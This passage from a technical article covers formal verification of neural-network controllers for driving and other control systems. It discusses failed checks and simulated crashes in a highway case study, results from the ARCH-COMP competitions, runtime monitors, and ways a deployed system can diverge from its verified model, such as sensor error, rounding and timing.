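| The network receives the true positions and speeds | assumed |
| Any further cars ahead are progressively faster, so they do not force the car directly ahead to stop | assumed |

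The network reads the states of up to five cars and scores three actions, "brake", "idle" and "accelerate". Prebet and colleagues checked only the case where it follows another car.

### Two networks that failed the check

The only step left in the safety argument was to check the networks, and both failed. NCubeV found 14,917 input regions in which the first network chose a forbidden action. Prebet and colleagues then started simulations from examples in these regions to see whether the forbidden actions led to crashes.

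| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the check | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Regions with forbidden actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the car ahead braked hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking | 996 | 0 |

The first network crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every crash. Prebet and colleagues attribute its behaviour largely to the training simulator, in which cars ahead rarely made emergency stops. The network had therefore learned little about them.

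They trained a second, smaller network with more emergency stops and more starts from within the invariant. It did not crash in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking, which suggests a crash rate below about 0.3% for starts of that kind. But the check found thousands of starts from which the network crashed. This does not show that the second network was worse than the first, because its check covered situations with up to five cars and the first network's check covered only two.

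In 181 of the ordinary simulations and 40 of those with hard braking, the car crashed even if it braked as hard as it could from the start. This contradicted the KeYmaera X proof, and it happened because the simulator's Euler method used coarse time steps. For example, a car braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. A simulation that uses the speed at the start of each step gives 10.5 m with ten steps per second and 10.05 m with 100. With finer steps, the false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

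The simulator's actions also differed from those in the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore accelerates towards 15 m/s when the network chooses "brake". The networks supplied with the case study used this configuration, so the proof did not apply to them, and Prebet and colleagues trained their own.

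A network that fails the check can still run behind a monitor, which tests each action against the envelope before the car carries it out. One version replaces a forbidden action with braking, and another chooses the permitted action that the network rates highest. Both versions reduced the first network's crashes under hard braking from 996 in 1,000 runs to none. The monitor enforces the condition that the network fails to meet, so the guarantee covers the network and monitor together.

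### Tools that analyse the whole closed loop

Other tools calculate where the plant can go under the network's control, without extracted rules or a control envelope. An annual competition compares them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which five tools attempted 12 problems. The table shows computing times for successful proofs by four of the five tools. "No" means that the tool did not prove the property, which may still be true.

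| Problem | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.6 s | 27 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 30 s | 3,485 s | no | no |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 1 s | no | 67 s | 2,399 s | no |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 423 s | 129 s | no | no |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2 s | 21 s | 5 s | 405 s |
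| Cart-pole | 10 s | smaller starting set only | no | no | no |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no | no | no | no |

Four of the tools also showed that an airplane controller violates its requirement. Three found a violation by the double-pendulum network labelled "more robust", which had a stricter requirement than the other double-pendulum network. These violations are in the networks themselves, so rule extraction cannot have introduced them.

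Cart-pole is difficult because the network computes a new action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10 seconds covered, and each action can enlarge the calculated set of states. CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting set. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needed the starting ranges of six variables to be a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original set.

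In spacecraft docking, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft through square roots of sums of squares. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement for the failures, since the plant and network are comparatively simple. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of states it calculated grew far too large.

The training method can matter as much as the verification tool. CORA verified the obstacle-avoiding robot about 200 times faster when the robot's network had been trained on sets of slightly different states instead of single states.

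The networks in the competition had at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The results also cover only the stated times. The cruise-control proof rules out a violation for five seconds, whereas a successful highway check would have covered a trip of any length.

Progress since then appears modest. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next competition, which used the same 12 problems and four of the five tools. CORA reached the same verdicts as in 2025. It still could not verify spacecraft docking, and it proved the cart-pole property only for the smaller starting set.

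The result from immrax, the fifth tool in 2025, shows that a proof can depend on how often the network updates its action. The other four tools model a network that computes an action at fixed intervals and holds it until the next update, whereas immrax models an action that changes continuously with the state. For a single pendulum with a control period of 0.05 seconds, the other four tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles within half a second and stays there until the end of the first second. With continuous control, immrax found a starting state from which the same network brings the pendulum into that range too late. Both results can be correct because they apply to different closed loops.

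### Differences that remain in the running system

Even a proof about the network itself uses a mathematical description of it, and the running system can differ from that description, for example because of sensor error. In the braking example, a sensor that overstates distances by 1 m reports 31 m when the obstacle is 30 m away, so the controller keeps cruising. It then brakes at 20 m, and after a full delay the car has exactly 10 m left and touches the obstacle. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can add it to the model, and a threshold of 31 m would be enough here. If the network takes a camera image as input while the rules use a distance, the transfer condition also requires a proof about the image processing.

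Computers also round numbers, while proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic. A small chip may store values in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Spread over 200 m, these levels are almost 0.8 m apart, so rounding can shift a braking threshold by up to 0.4 m. If the threshold falls from 30 to 29.6 m, the worst run ends in a crash. Rounding can also reverse a decision when two actions have nearly equal scores. An exact tree and its network could then act differently when deployed, even though they are identical in exact arithmetic.

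The program around the network can also contain faults. It loads the weights, scales the inputs and selects the action with the highest score. If it passes the speed in km/h to a network trained on m/s, the proof about the weights remains correct but the car behaves differently. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) therefore check the program as well in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*. They first compute a set of states from which the car can always stay safe. A software model checker then examines the surrounding code, and a network verifier examines the network. Together, the checks must show that one decision from any state in the set leads back into the set. Induction extends this result to any number of decisions.

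Nenchev and colleagues verified or refuted several types of cruise and lane-keeping controllers within minutes. Their result depends on the model behind the safe set and on the tools they used. They also divided driving into speed control and steering, but a car that takes a bend too fast can leave its lane, so each controller's proof relies on limits that the other has to respect.

Timing on the real hardware can also differ from the model. The braking model assumes that the controller decides instantly. If the computer needs 0.1 seconds, the car travels another metre before the brakes engage, and the 30 m rule can no longer guarantee a stop in time. Clavière and colleagues allow for computing time in their model of ACAS Xu by applying each command one control period after the reading it is based on. That period is one second, in which two aircraft flying towards each other at 700 and 600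 feet per second come 1,300 feet closer, and the model counts any distance below 500 feet as a collision. The computer still has to finish within that second. Their model also assumes that the aircraft adopts a new turn rate immediately, which they acknowledge is not quite realistic.

Retraining changes the weights, so it requires a new check, and the amount of work depends on the method. With an extracted tree, it may mean extracting the tree again and proving that the new tree agrees with the network. In the highway case, the proof about the physics did not depend on any particular network, so Prebet and colleagues could reuse it for their second network and had to repeat only the NCubeV computation. Clavière and colleagues assume that the weights stay fixed while the system runs. A controller that keeps learning in service, like the F-15 network in the early NASA work, would need a new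 check after every update or a monitor that tests each action.

Finally, the plant can leave the range the model allows, as it did on the wet road in the braking example. A car that cuts in from another lane is outside the single-lane model altogether.

Software can watch for some of these departures by comparing each observed change of state with those the model permits. Prebet and colleagues intended their second type of monitor to do this, so that it would intervene only while the traffic behaved as modelled. But the simulator departed from the model so often that this test would have switched the monitor off in most states. They therefore tested only whether the current state lies in the invariant, and even then had to relax the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds that the model rules out.
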